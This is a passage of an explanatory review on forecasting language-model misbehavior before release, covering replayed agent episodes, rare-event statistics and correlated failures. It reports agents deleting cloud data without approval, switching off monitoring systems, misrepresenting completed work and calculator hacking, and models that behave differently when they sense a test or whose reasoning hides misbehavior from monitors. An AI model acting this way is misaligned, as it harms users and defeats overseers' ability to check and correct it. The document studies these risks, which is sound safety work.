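The copy could usually spot conventional tests from their format, such as an exam-style question or a request for a file with a standard name. Replay has few such clues because the conversation is real up to the last reply. Unexpectedly, there were slightly fewer signs of awareness of being tested in the replay than in real use. In a web forum discussion of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, one reply attributed this to tool errors and other surprises, which tend to make the model suspicious.

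### Replaying the work of agents

Agents are much harder to replay than chatbots. A coding agent may call tools hundreds of times in one episode, and many of those calls depend on files or services that have changed since. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems would risk causing the harm being forecast.

Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model, GPT-5.4, simulate the tools' responses. To make the responses realistic, they gave GPT-5.4 the original episode, a copy of the code as it was at the time, a database of past tool calls with their responses, and read-only access to some network services. They used about 120,000 episodes in which OpenAI employees worked with Codex.

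They then showed another model pairs of episodes, one real and one simulated, and asked it to pick the real one. It mistook the simulation for the real episode 11.6% of the time without the extra information and 49.5% of the time with all of it, almost exactly the 50% expected from guessing. According to OpenAI, when they replayed GPT-5.4's episodes with GPT-5.4 itself, the misbehavior rates were just about within the error bars of the real ones.

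This shows that the replay resembles the past, but a forecast must accurately predict how the next model will behave. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model in April, forecast slightly more misbehavior from GPT-5.5 than from GPT-5.4, nearly all of it minor. Serious misbehavior, meaning behavior a user would not expect and would strongly object to, occurred in about 0.01% of the replays for both models.

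The best evidence so far that such forecasts work for agents comes from OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026). Replay predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in that series, would take serious unwanted actions more often than GPT-5.5. These include deleting cloud data without approval and switching off monitoring systems. When OpenAI monitored its employees' real use of the model, it saw increases "of similar magnitude". However, the forecast was not completely independent of that use, because some of the replayed episodes came from employees' work with a nearly finished version of GPT-5.6 Sol.

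In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported a replay of 54,218 coding tasks. The monitor flagged serious misbehavior in 34 of Astra's episodes and 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's, about 1 in 1,600 and 1 in 740. If the flags were independent, chance would rarely produce a gap that large. But Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of the replays, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original episodes, which came from a mixture of models. Astra still received about 57% fewer serious flags when tasks where either model showed such awareness were left out, but this check can't remove cases where a model suspected a test without saying so.

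The grader has a similar weakness: it depends heavily on what the model writes in its reasoning. According to the same card, Astra's reasoning reveals misbehavior less often than earlier models' reasoning did. Some of the apparent improvement could therefore come from misbehavior going undetected, although many of the most destructive actions are obvious without the reasoning.

### Forecasts by outsiders

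Only OpenAI has access to its users' conversations, so outsiders cannot repeat the main study or use the persistence baseline. Williams and colleagues tested whether public data could be used instead by replaying 100,000 conversations from WildChat with GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. WildChat's conversations date from 2023 and 2024, and its users agreed to publication in return for free access to ChatGPT. Forecasts from WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from OpenAI's recent conversations. The researchers also used WildChat to predict which of two models would misbehave less often, and were right 63.9% of the time.

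Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, extended the test to five models and 19 behaviors. The forecasts had a correlation of 0.65 with the real rates, and 95% of them were within a factor of 11 of the real rate. That is accurate enough to tell common failures from rare ones, but not to forecast how many complaints to expect. For the six behaviors most relevant to agents, such as lying about tools, the errors were about 37 times larger than for the rest. This is unsurprising, since about two-thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages, and 3% contained only a greeting. The WildChat conversations did elicit calculator hacking from GPT-5.1 at close to its real rate, even though they took place before anyone had seen the behavior.

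They also used WildChat to compare 15 models from four companies, with an OpenAI model as the judge. For 11 of these models, the ranking was almost identical to one from Petri, an Anthropic tool that tests models in invented high-stakes situations (rank correlation 0.97). Sheahan and Carroll suggest that both methods may be measuring how well the models behave in general. Without the other companies' usage data, they could not check whether the forecast rates were right.

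### Forecasts without a score

OpenAI has continued to publish forecasts, but checking them has been difficult. In the GPT-5.5 card, it called the method experimental and warned of "sometimes significant biases". By July it had changed the method so much that it could no longer compare the GPT-5.5 forecasts fairly with the real rates. OpenAI said it would prioritize such comparisons for future releases.

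The revised replay reproduced GPT-5.5's known behavior with a reported median error of 1.2-fold for disallowed content and 1.5-fold for misaligned behavior. The errors for disallowed content were mostly consistent with chance, but several for misaligned behavior were too large to be explained by chance. These figures include only the error from the environment, so a real forecast could be less accurate.

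For GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT, OpenAI now forecasts changes by comparing two simulations, which removes some of the bias. It predicted about as much disallowed content overall as from GPT-5.5, with 40% more sexual content and about 40% fewer harmful replies about mental health, and about 30% less misrepresentation of completed work. The replay produced no calculator hacking, but the replay for GPT-5.4 had missed about 95% of it, so that forecast will be worth checking.

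## Can behaviors too rare to appear in testing be forecast?

Replaying ordinary conversations can measure a behavior only if it appears in the sample. When a test finds no failures, the true rate may be zero, or it may be too low for a test of that size to detect.

If a test of n episodes finds no failures, statisticians put a 95% upper bound of about 3/n on the failure rate. If each episode fails independently with probability p, the chance of no failures in n episodes is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is 5% when p is about 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. At any higher rate, the test would have had a more than 95% chance of finding a failure. A clean test of a million episodes is therefore consistent with a rate of up to about 3 in a million, or about 3,000 failures in a billion episodes.

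If a failure occurs in 1 in a million episodes on average, a test of a million episodes has only a 63% chance of finding one, and raising that chance to 95% takes 3 million episodes. Measuring a failure rate takes even more episodes than detecting a single failure. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) calculates that estimating a rate of 1 in 100,000 with a relative standard error of 10% requires about 10 million runs.

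These figures assume that episodes are independent. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) warns that agents break this assumption when one task affects the next through memory or tools.

### Extrapolating from near misses

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) uses near misses to forecast failures that testing has not yet produced. It starts from a query's elicitation probability, which is the chance that the model shows a given behavior when it answers that query once. Queries with elicitation probabilities of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in a billion will both almost certainly pass a single test, so a count of failures will rarely distinguish them, even though the first is much closer to failing.

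The method has five steps:

1. Take a sample of queries and estimate the elicitation probability p of each, either by generating many answers or by calculating it from the probabilities the model gives to each word.
2. Convert each p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), using natural logarithms. A probability of 0.0001 becomes −2.2, 0.001 becomes −1.9 and 0.5 becomes 0.37.
3. Take the ten highest scores and estimate the share S of all queries that would score higher than each. In a sample of 1,000, the highest score marks roughly the top 1 in 1,000 queries and the tenth highest marks the top 1 in 100.
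4. Fit a straight line, log S = aψ + b, to these ten points.
5. For a deployment of n queries, find the score that 1 query in n should exceed, ψ = −(log n + b)/a, and convert it back to a probability, p = exp(−exp(−ψ)).

If we write the probability that the worst query produces the behavior as 10 to the power −k, a straight line on the double-logarithm scale means that every tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies k by the same factor. For example, if the line passes through a probability of 1 in 10,000 for the top 1 in 100 queries and 1 in 1,000 for the top 1 in 1,000, then k has fallen from 4 to 3, and each further tenfold increase multiplies it by three quarters.

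| Number of queries | k | Elicitation probability of the worst query |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 | 0.01% (measured) |
| 1,000 | 3 | 0.1% (measured) |
| 10,000 | 2.25 | 0.56% |
| 100,000 | 1.69 | 2.1% |
| 1 million | 1.27 | 5.4% |
| 1 billion | 0.53 | 29% |

We can expect a straight line because of extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest of many random draws. For a wide range of distributions, the distribution of the maximum approaches one of three standard forms. In one of these, the Gumbel distribution, log S is almost a straight line far out in the tail. Jones and colleagues chose the Gumbel form by analogy with the way a language model's prediction error falls during training. The straight line is therefore a reasonable guess, and the case for it depends on how accurate the forecasts are.

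The forecasts cover several kinds of risk, two of which matter most here:

- **Worst-query risk** is the highest elicitation probability among the n queries, max(p₁, …, pₙ).
- **Aggregate risk** is the chance of at least one failure when the model answers each query once, 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

The aggregate risk, which is the chance that at least one query elicits the behavior, can be much higher than the worst-query risk, which is the chance for the single most dangerous query. If 10,000 queries each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of eliciting the behavior, the worst-query risk is 0.01% and the aggregate risk is 63%. To forecast aggregate risk, the researchers simulate a deployment, using measured probabilities for ordinary queries and a fitted line to estimate the probabilities for the most dangerous ones.

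### How good are the forecasts?

For the main test, a language model wrote 100,000 queries requesting information about each of 19 dangerous substances. Jones and colleagues used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others, then compared the forecasts with the measured values. They did this for four Claude models. To save computing, they mostly measured the probability of one particular sentence, which is only a proxy for the chance of any harmful answer.

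The forecasts of worst-query risk were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when forecasting from 900 queries to 90,000. The researchers also tried a log-normal method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten. It underestimated the risk in 72% of cases, compared with 34% for the line method. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they give developers false confidence.

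The line's forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, or a factor of about 50, compared with about 250 for the log-normal method. If 72% of the line's forecasts were off by no more than a factor of ten, the rest must have been off by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. But most of the probabilities were tiny, so the average absolute error was less than 0.02.

The researchers used 1,000 queries to forecast aggregate risk for deployments of up to 500,000 queries, with an average error of 1.3 on the same scale, or a factor of about 20. They had to reuse queries for deployments of more than 100,000.

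The method did better in a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, where the researchers generated at least 100 answers to each query and checked them for a telltale keyword. The average error was 0.17, or a factor of 1.5. When no query in the sample had an elicitation probability above 50% but one in the deployment did, the forecast predicted this 75% of the time. The researchers also forecast how often Claude would choose a misaligned option, such as resisting shutdown, in multiple-choice questions under different system prompts. These errors were small too, but a model's choice between two written options may not reflect what it would do as an agent.

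These tests all extrapolate by a factor of 1,000 at most. Going from 1,000 queries to a billion is a factor of a million, and nobody has checked a forecast over that range. The extra distance is small on a logarithmic plot, as Jones and colleagues suggest, but the forecast depends on the line staying straight over the whole range.

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) tested the method on 85,601 prompts from real WildChat users that were marked as toxic, measuring the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. For all 11 models, the forecast probability for the worst prompt was too low at some deployment sizes. At the size where each model's forecast was least accurate, the actual probability was typically 5 to 246 times the forecast. Larger models were no more predictable than smaller ones.

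This test was harsh because the researchers fitted the line to samples of only 44 prompts, less than half the smallest sample in the original study, and reported the result for each model at the deployment size where the forecast was worst. But forecasts did not steadily improve with more data. On a similar measure for one small model, with deployments ten times the size of the sample, on average the forecasts from 1,000 prompts were too low, those from 5,000 slightly too high, and those from 25,000 clearly too high.

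The theory helps explain this. Schwarzer and Niekum show that when the tail is straight, fitting a line to the top ten scores tends to produce an overestimate, which is consistent with the low share of underestimates in the original study. A tail that bends can push the error in either direction, and how it bends depends on the model and the behavior. A developer therefore can't assume that the forecast will be an overestimate.

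One proposed remedy is to train the model until its worst failures become easier to forecast. In a game where a small model must keep a password secret, this reduced the squared forecast error about 60-fold. On toxic prompts, early versions of the training ruined the models, which answered mostly in asterisks. A gentler version cut the squared error by a factor of 3.2 and left ordinary replies almost unaffected. The largest model trained this way had 8 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models. A model trained to lower a particular risk score may also fail in ways that the score doesn't measure.

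### Making failures common, then correcting for it

Estimating small elicitation probabilities takes a lot of computation. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) reduce the computation needed with importance sampling, a standard method for rare events. They adjust the model's internal activations to make it less likely to refuse, so it fails much more often. They then generate answers from this altered model and weight each failure to correct for the alteration.

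The weight is the probability of that answer under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. The estimate is the sum of the weights of all the failures, divided by the total number of answers. For example, suppose a model can fail on some query by giving either answer A or answer B:

| Answer | Original model | Altered model | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure A | 0.00008 | 0.4 | 0.0002 |
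| Failure B | 0.00002 | 0.2 | 0.0001 |
| No failure | 0.9999 | 0.4 | not counted |

The true failure probability is 1 in 10,000. If 500 answers from the altered model include 190 of A and 110 of B, the estimate is (190 × 0.0002 + 110 × 0.0001) ÷ 500 = 0.000098, which is 2% too low. A tester who took 500 answers from the original model would have a 95% chance of seeing no failures.

Angell and colleagues tested this on 313 harmful requests from a standard benchmark, with another language model judging the answers. Their estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. About 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000.

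They also used ordinary sampling to show how much harmful behavior a test can miss when it draws only one answer per request. The table gives the share of requests that drew a harmful answer when the model answered once, always picking the most likely word, and when it answered 10,000 times with normal randomness.

| Model | One answer | At least one of 10,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
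| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

A deployed model might get similar questions from 10,000 different people, even though few people would ask the same question 10,000 times. Some of these figures may be too high because the judge makes mistakes, and a judge that is accurate enough for common failures may be useless for rare ones. If the judge wrongly flagged 1 harmless answer in 10,000, it would flag at least one answer to 63% of the requests even if the model never failed. Olmo's 17.9% suggests that false alarms were rarer than 1 in 10,000, at least for Olmo's answers.

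Small changes in wording could also raise or lower the chance of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. The researchers had a language model write 25 versions of each of 309 requests, without trying to trick the target model. In one case, rewording raised the estimate for Llama-3.1-8B from about 1 in 8 million to 28%. The researchers then used ordinary sampling to check the most dangerous versions of 100 requests. In 100 answers to each, Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful answer to 11% of the original requests and 61% of the reworded ones. An estimate for one query is therefore weak evidence of how the model will respond to other people who want the same thing.

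### When the altered model fails differently

Importance sampling works badly if the altered model rarely produces a failure that the original model produces more often. In the example above, suppose there is also a failure C, with a probability of 3 in 10,000 under the original model and 1 in 10,000 under the altered one. The true failure probability is then 4 in 10,000. In about 95% of samples of 500, C never appears and the estimate stays near 1 in 10,000. In the rest, C appears with a weight of 3 and raises the estimate to at least 61 in 10,000. The estimates are right on average, but almost every one is badly wrong, and most of the samples contain no sign of the error.

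*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) retested the method of Angell and colleagues on Llama-3.1-8B, averaging five runs of about 1,000 samples each. The method's estimates were 31% and 44% too low for two categories of harmful request, and 129% too high for a third, rarer category.

Liu and colleagues were promoting a rival method. Also, failures in the first two categories weren't very rare, with probabilities of 2.6% and 3.8%. The original method adds little at such rates, because 1,000 ordinary answers would have included dozens of failures, enough to estimate their probability with less than 20% error in a typical run.

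The rival method leaves the model unchanged. It generates many answers in parallel and pauses them at intervals. At each pause, it copies the unfinished answers that seem to be heading toward failure, drops some of the others, and adjusts the weight given to each answer to compensate. Its errors ranged from 14% to 26% across the three categories.

The rival method is also more accurate when the definition of failure changes. In a test with a small story-writing model, Liu and colleagues widened the definition of a toxic story after generating the samples, then reused those samples to estimate the new rate. The method of Angell and colleagues underestimated that rate by 58%, because its altered model had produced samples concentrated on the old kind of failure. The rival method's errors were 1% to 14%.

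Agents act over many turns, but Angell and colleagues tested their method only on single answers from models that do not reason before answering. Their formula for longer conversations multiplies the weights of all the turns together. If the two models' probabilities differ by a factor of two in either direction at each of 20 turns, the final weight could be anything from about a millionth to a million. The estimate would then depend almost entirely on a handful of episodes. The method also requires access to the model's internal workings, which outsiders don't have for most leading models.

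### Queries missing from the sample

Importance sampling and extrapolation can be combined. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) suggests using precise estimates for individual queries as inputs to the forecasts of Jones and colleagues. But better estimates help only if future queries come from the same distribution as the sampled ones.

Angell and colleagues tested predictions for unseen queries and got good results, but almost every unseen query was closely related to queries already measured. The test used 7,725 rewordings of 309 requests. A random 30% of the rewordings were used to predict the highest risks among the other 70%, and that 30% included, on average, seven or eight versions of each request. The test shows that the method can handle new wordings, but it included no new subjects.

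Failures can depend on very specific inputs. Kim and colleagues gave three models about 100,000 versions of the same school mathematics problem, changing the names and numbers, and repeated this with other problems. In the clearest case for each model, a single value accounted for 81% to 86% of the failures. One model kept getting the multiplication wrong when the problem included the fraction 2/7. Testers can use this clustering to concentrate on the inputs that cause failures and then reweight the results, which reduced the number of runs by a factor of up to 156. But clustering also makes the overall failure rate sensitive to how often those inputs occur. If 82% of failures come from one value and that value becomes twice as common, the overall rate rises by about 80%.

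A failure probability therefore depends on both the model and the set of queries. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) generate artificial prompts from a precisely defined distribution and estimate how often a model responds with, for instance, an extremely long answer. Their estimates for the same model differed substantially between prompt distributions. They say these figures are useful for comparing models under controlled conditions but are not estimates of how often the behavior occurs in real use.

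Even a test sample drawn from the deployment distribution can miss a rare kind of query. Schwarzer and Niekum give the example of a prompt type that makes up 1 in 100 million queries and usually makes the model fail. A test of a million queries would probably include none, while a deployment of 10 billion would include about 100. If these prompts have nothing in common with the rest, no method of extrapolating from the scores of ordinary queries can predict their failures.

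The same argument shows why it isn't enough to check that test queries resemble real ones overall. Suppose two in every billion real queries are of a very dangerous kind that is absent from the tests. Test and real queries would be practically identical by most overall measures, yet a deployment of a billion queries would include at least one of the dangerous kind 86% of the time. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that, for two standard measures of difference, the forecast error can be arbitrarily large however small the difference is, if the deployment is big enough.

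Jones and colleagues did not study how queries change after a model's release, but they name two likely causes. Attackers adjust their queries to the model, and users find new uses for it as its abilities grow. A sample taken before release can't include attacks that nobody has invented or tasks that nobody has yet given to an agent. The forecasts also leave out any behavior that nobody thought to define, because each method needs a rule for recognizing a failure.

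A forecaster can allow for some of this with a margin. If dangerous queries might be up to ten times as common in real use as in the sample, a result of Schwarzer and Niekum implies that the forecaster should plan for ten times as many queries. In the earlier example, the forecaster would use the forecast for 10 million queries for a deployment of one million, and the worst-query risk would rise from 5.4% to 11%. No margin is large enough to cover kinds of query that have zero probability in the sample distribution.

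## How much does averaging help when instances share the same faults?

If each of a million episodes in a month independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a wrong deletion, the monthly count will usually be within about 60 of 1,000. But instances of one model have the same weights, and often the same instructions and tools. A fault in any of these can raise the chance of failure in every episode, and averaging over more episodes does not remove that increase.

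### The variance of a correlated failure rate

Let p again be the probability that an episode fails. The pairwise correlation ρ (rho) measures how much more often two episodes fail together than they would if they were independent. Two independent episodes both fail with probability p², and two correlated ones with probability p² + ρp(1 − p). If ρ is 0, the episodes are uncorrelated, and if it is 1, they all succeed or all fail.

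The variance of the number of failures in n episodes has two parts. Each episode contributes its own variance, p(1 − p), and each of the n(n − 1) ordered pairs contributes a covariance of ρp(1 − p). Dividing the total by n² gives the variance of the failure rate:

p(1 − p)[ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]

The second term in the brackets shrinks toward zero as n grows. The first stays the same however many episodes there are.

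Suppose that wrong deletions in any two episodes have a correlation of 0.001. After learning of a failure in one episode, a forecaster should then put the chance of failure in any other at about 2 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 1,000. A million episodes form about 500 billion pairs, and their small covariances add up. They raise the standard deviation of the monthly count from about 32 to about 1,000, which is as large as the expected count.

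The effective sample size is the number of independent episodes that would give as precise an estimate of the rate as the correlated ones do. It equals n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ), which can never exceed 1/ρ. Here, the million episodes give only as much precision as about 1,000 independent ones, in which we would expect a single failure.

| Correlation | Standard deviation of the count | Effective sample size |
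|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32 | 1,000,000 |
| 0.000001 | 45 | 500,000 |
| 0.00001 | 105 | 91,000 |
| 0.0001 | 318 | 9,900 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 0.01 | 3,160 | 100 |

The formula comes from survey research, where people in the same household tend to give similar answers. *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) applies it to repeated attempts by a language model. The paper also shows that when the correlation varies between pairs, the formula still holds with the average correlation.

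The quantity 1 + (n − 1)ρ is the square of Lexis's Q, so anyone with a series of past counts can estimate the correlation ρ. For English births, a Q of 1.6 with 730,000 births a year implies a ρ of about 0.000002. The 10% monthly drift in the earlier example corresponds to a ρ of 0.00001, the third row of the table.

### A rate that nobody knows in advance

The basic law of large numbers requires independent draws. In the 1930s, the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti studied a weaker condition called exchangeability. Episodes are exchangeable if their order carries no information, so a forecaster considers any 100 episodes as likely to be the ones that fail as any other 100. De Finetti proved that an unlimited series of exchangeable episodes behaves as though someone first drew a hidden failure rate at random, and every episode then failed independently at that rate.

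The average therefore still converges, but to the hidden rate rather than the forecaster's p, which is only an average over the rates that seemed possible beforehand. The coin with either two heads or two tails is the extreme case, where the hidden rate is 0 or 1 and the correlation is 1.

De Finetti's result also implies that the correlation ρ is the variance of the hidden rate divided by p(1 − p). If p and ρ are both 0.001, the hidden rate has a standard deviation of about 0.001, so the forecaster's uncertainty about the rate is about as large as the rate's expected value.

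For rare failures, this reduces to ρ ≈ p × r², where r is the relative error of the forecast. The forecast is then about as precise as an estimate based on 1/r² observed failures, so a 10% error corresponds to 100 observed failures and a 100% error to one.

OpenAI's forecasts from replayed conversations had a median error of 1.5-fold. If the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, r is about 0.66, and each forecast is as informative as observing two or three failures. This may overstate the forecasts' value, since a bell curve of that width would hardly ever produce an error as large as the one for calculator hacking.

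So a shared fault can be very hard to forecast but quick to measure once it exists. Suppose testers suspect a fault that would cause a wrong deletion in 1 in 500 episodes, and they think there is a 50% chance that it is real. If nothing else causes wrong deletions, the month will have either none or about 2,000. The expected count is 1,000, and the standard deviation is again about 1,000.

At a million episodes a month, about 1,400 run in the first hour. If the fault is real, there is a 94% chance of at least one deletion in that hour, and there should be about 67 deletions by the end of the first day. The forecast for the rest of the month then has a standard deviation of only about 44 deletions.

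This works only if someone notices the deletions and their rate then stays constant. If the developer changes the model mid-month, the episodes before and after the change are no longer exchangeable, and the forecaster has a second hidden rate to measure. If a fault does all its damage in the first hour, the forecaster has no time to measure its rate before the damage is done.

### Same correlation, different worst cases

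The correlation determines the variance of the hidden rate but not the shape of its distribution. Each of the four populations in this table runs a million episodes a month, with an average of about 1,000 failures and a correlation of about 0.001.

| How the failure rate varies | Typical month | Worst month in 100 | Worst month in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fault is present in half of all months | 0 or 2,000 | 2,100 | 2,200 |
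| The rate varies smoothly (a beta distribution) | 700 | 4,600 | 14,000 |
| A serious fault occurs in 1 month in 100 | 900 | 11,000 | 11,000 |
| All episodes occasionally share one outcome | 1,000 | 1,100 | 1,000,000 |

The last row is the "common-shock" model that *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (Anchan and Sen, 2026) uses as an example. With probability ρ, every episode has the same outcome, and otherwise the episodes are independent. In nearly every month, the number of failures is close to 1,000, as it would be if failures were always independent. About once in a thousand months there are no failures, and about once in a million months every episode fails.

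Nobody could tell from a few years of records that this population has the same correlation as the others, because the estimate of ρ would be close to zero until the disaster happened. In the first population, one year of records would be enough to show the whole pattern.

The correlation limits how often a bad month can occur. With these figures, Cantelli's inequality, a standard result, implies that the failure rate can exceed ten times its average in at most 1.2% of months. Anchan and Sen derive a similar bound on the chance that a majority of copies fail. With a failure rate of 5.5% and a correlation of 0.12, that chance is 0.7% under the common-shock model and could be as high as 3.1% under others. For the million coding agents, the bound is about 4 in a million.

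### Identical weights, independent failures

If the failure rate is known and the inputs are independent, the failures of identical instances are independent, just as the results are independent when a million people each roll a die with the same known bias. Failures are correlated when the forecaster is unsure of the rate, or when the episodes share something else, such as an input or a server.

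The two Django tasks from earlier, which the agent solves 90% and 10% of the time, show how much the inputs matter. Here are three ways to assign 10,000 runs of that same agent:

- **Split evenly.** Exactly half the runs get each task. The standard deviation of the number of successes is 30, as before.
- **Drawn separately.** A coin toss decides the task for each run. The standard deviation is 50.
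- **Drawn once.** One coin toss decides the task for all 10,000 runs. There will be about 9,000 successes or about 1,000, and the standard deviation is 4,000.

The expected number of successes is 5,000 in every case, and the weights never change. In the third case, any two runs have a correlation of 0.64, entirely because they get the same task.

Measurements on real models show the same thing. Bay and Yearick analyzed a small Llama model's attempts at 500 competition mathematics problems, made 256 times each in five sessions. The outcomes of two attempts at the same randomly chosen problem had a correlation of 0.40. After they accounted for each problem's success rate, the correlation fell to about 0.0007.

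Treating a correlation of 0.0007 as zero is reasonable for 256 attempts, since it reduces the effective number of independent attempts only to about 217. But for a million attempts at one problem, it would reduce the effective number to about 1,400. A correlation too small to matter in a laboratory can still account for most of the error in a large deployment, and few experiments are big enough to measure one reliably.

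In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, Zhang and Martinez (2025) asked seven open models to judge whether answers to reasoning questions were correct. Each model judged every answer ten times. On their main set of questions, the correlation between judgments of the same answer ranged from 0.50 to 0.93, so ten judgments gave only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. Larger models did not do noticeably better than smaller ones.

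They also fitted a standard statistical model that assumes the repeated judgments are independent. In all 42 of their test settings, the model's 95% interval for the rate of wrongly accepted answers excluded the rate based on human labels.

This is consistent with the near-zero figure from Bay and Yearick because Zhang and Martinez did not subtract the differences between questions, which account for most of the correlation in both studies. A given model misjudges some answers nearly every time and others hardly ever.

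A small test by Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *More Agents, More Reliable?*, shows how extreme this can be. Three models each read official web pages about nine chemicals ten times and listed the hazard warnings. The weakest model, a small version of Qwen, failed 30 of its 90 runs, and these were all ten runs on three of the chemicals. All seven failures by Gemini 2.5 Flash came from a single chemical. Tunctürk and colleagues say that their 267 usable runs could be worth anywhere from 9 to 267 independent ones. (Both models ran at temperature zero, which makes repeated failures more likely.)

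Averaging can also help less when inputs are similar but not identical. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a test of advice on industrial maintenance, has about 45 questions built from each underlying rule. Across 30 models, the correlation between a model's results on questions from the same rule was 0.87 to 0.91, so about 40 questions gave only as much information as one independent question. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) warns that safety tests have the same weakness, because developers often generate many prompts from a few templates.

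Instances given the same prompt can still behave differently. That paper cites a safety test that collected five responses from Anthropic's Claude 2 to each of 328 prompts. Four prompts led to a harmful response, and for one of those, only about half of the responses were harmful.

Inputs in ordinary use are more varied than in most tests. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) examined votes from Arena, a site where people enter their own prompts and compare two models' answers. Prompts there rarely repeat, and allowing for correlation within a prompt had almost no effect on the standard errors. The data are human preferences, not failures, but they suggest that shared prompts may cause little correlation in ordinary chat.

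Coding agents might have more inputs in common, since many projects use the same popular libraries. Suppose a million episodes have a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, with a correlation of 0.4 between failures in episodes that share an input and none between the rest. If the episodes come in groups of ten with the same input, the standard deviation of the number of failures is 68. With groups of 1,000, it is about 630.

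A forecast for a whole deployment depends most on the correlation between instances working on unrelated tasks, but none of these studies measured it. Repeated attempts at one problem cannot reveal this correlation. Measuring it would require counts from many periods of real use, like the ones Lexis had for births.

### Do different models fail together?

Most research on shared failures compares different models. Researchers call it algorithmic monoculture when many decision-makers rely on the same model, or on models so similar that they make the same mistakes. Whether different models share failures matters for forecasts too, because running a population of agents on several models would make their failures less correlated only if those models failed on different things.

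In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) collected multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards, one with 349 models and the other with 71. For each pair of models, they counted how often both chose the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong.

| Data | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
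| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed on wrong answers more often. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. A model from Google and one from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, chose the same wrong answer 99.9% of the time.

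Kim and colleagues then simulated a job market in which 20 firms rank the same applicants for the same kind of job, and each firm interviews its top quarter. If the firms ranked applicants at random, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interview anywhere. If all the firms used one identical ranking, 75% would get none. When each firm picked one of 20 language models at random, about 20% got none. Using different models therefore prevented most of the exclusion that a single ranking would cause, but still left far more applicants without an interview than independent decisions would have.

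Combining the opinions of several models has a similar limit. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, on 1,000 items with 100 human labels each. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39, which makes nine votes worth about 2.2 independent ones. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model was right 71.8% of the time.

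The closest evidence on agents comes from software. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers write the same missile-defense program separately. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI agents in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026). They used five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages to produce 69 programs, 48 of which passed an entry test. They then ran each program on the same million random inputs.

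Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with 115 expected if failures were independent. Within each of the three languages, the number was 419, which suggests that nearly all the joint failures came from one mistake repeated in different languages. Ron and colleagues traced the most common fault to geometry. Many agents computed the circle through three points, when the specification required the smallest circle that contains them.

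Voting still helped when Ron and colleagues combined the programs in threes and took the majority result. The average number of failures fell from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups of three. One program, with 10,469 failures, accounted for more than half of all failures by single programs. Without it, single programs would have averaged about 173 failures, so much of the gain came from outvoting that program.

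Among the 17,296 possible groups of three, 68% never failed. The worst group failed 419 times, and the groups that failed at least once averaged about 416 failures. Voting removed most of the faults that only one program had, but it didn't remove the common geometry mistake when two of the three programs made it. Averaging works much the same way in the variance formula, where it shrinks one term and leaves the other unchanged. The study has only one program from each combination of agent, model and language, so we can't tell whether repeated runs of a single agent would have made the geometry mistake every time.

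Forecasts by AI models also tend to be wrong in the same direction. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for probabilities on 568 questions with known answers. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77. By the usual formula, averaging their three forecasts reduces error about as much as averaging 1.2 independent ones. Spiro compares this correlation with values of 0.1 to 0.3 reported elsewhere for human forecasters.

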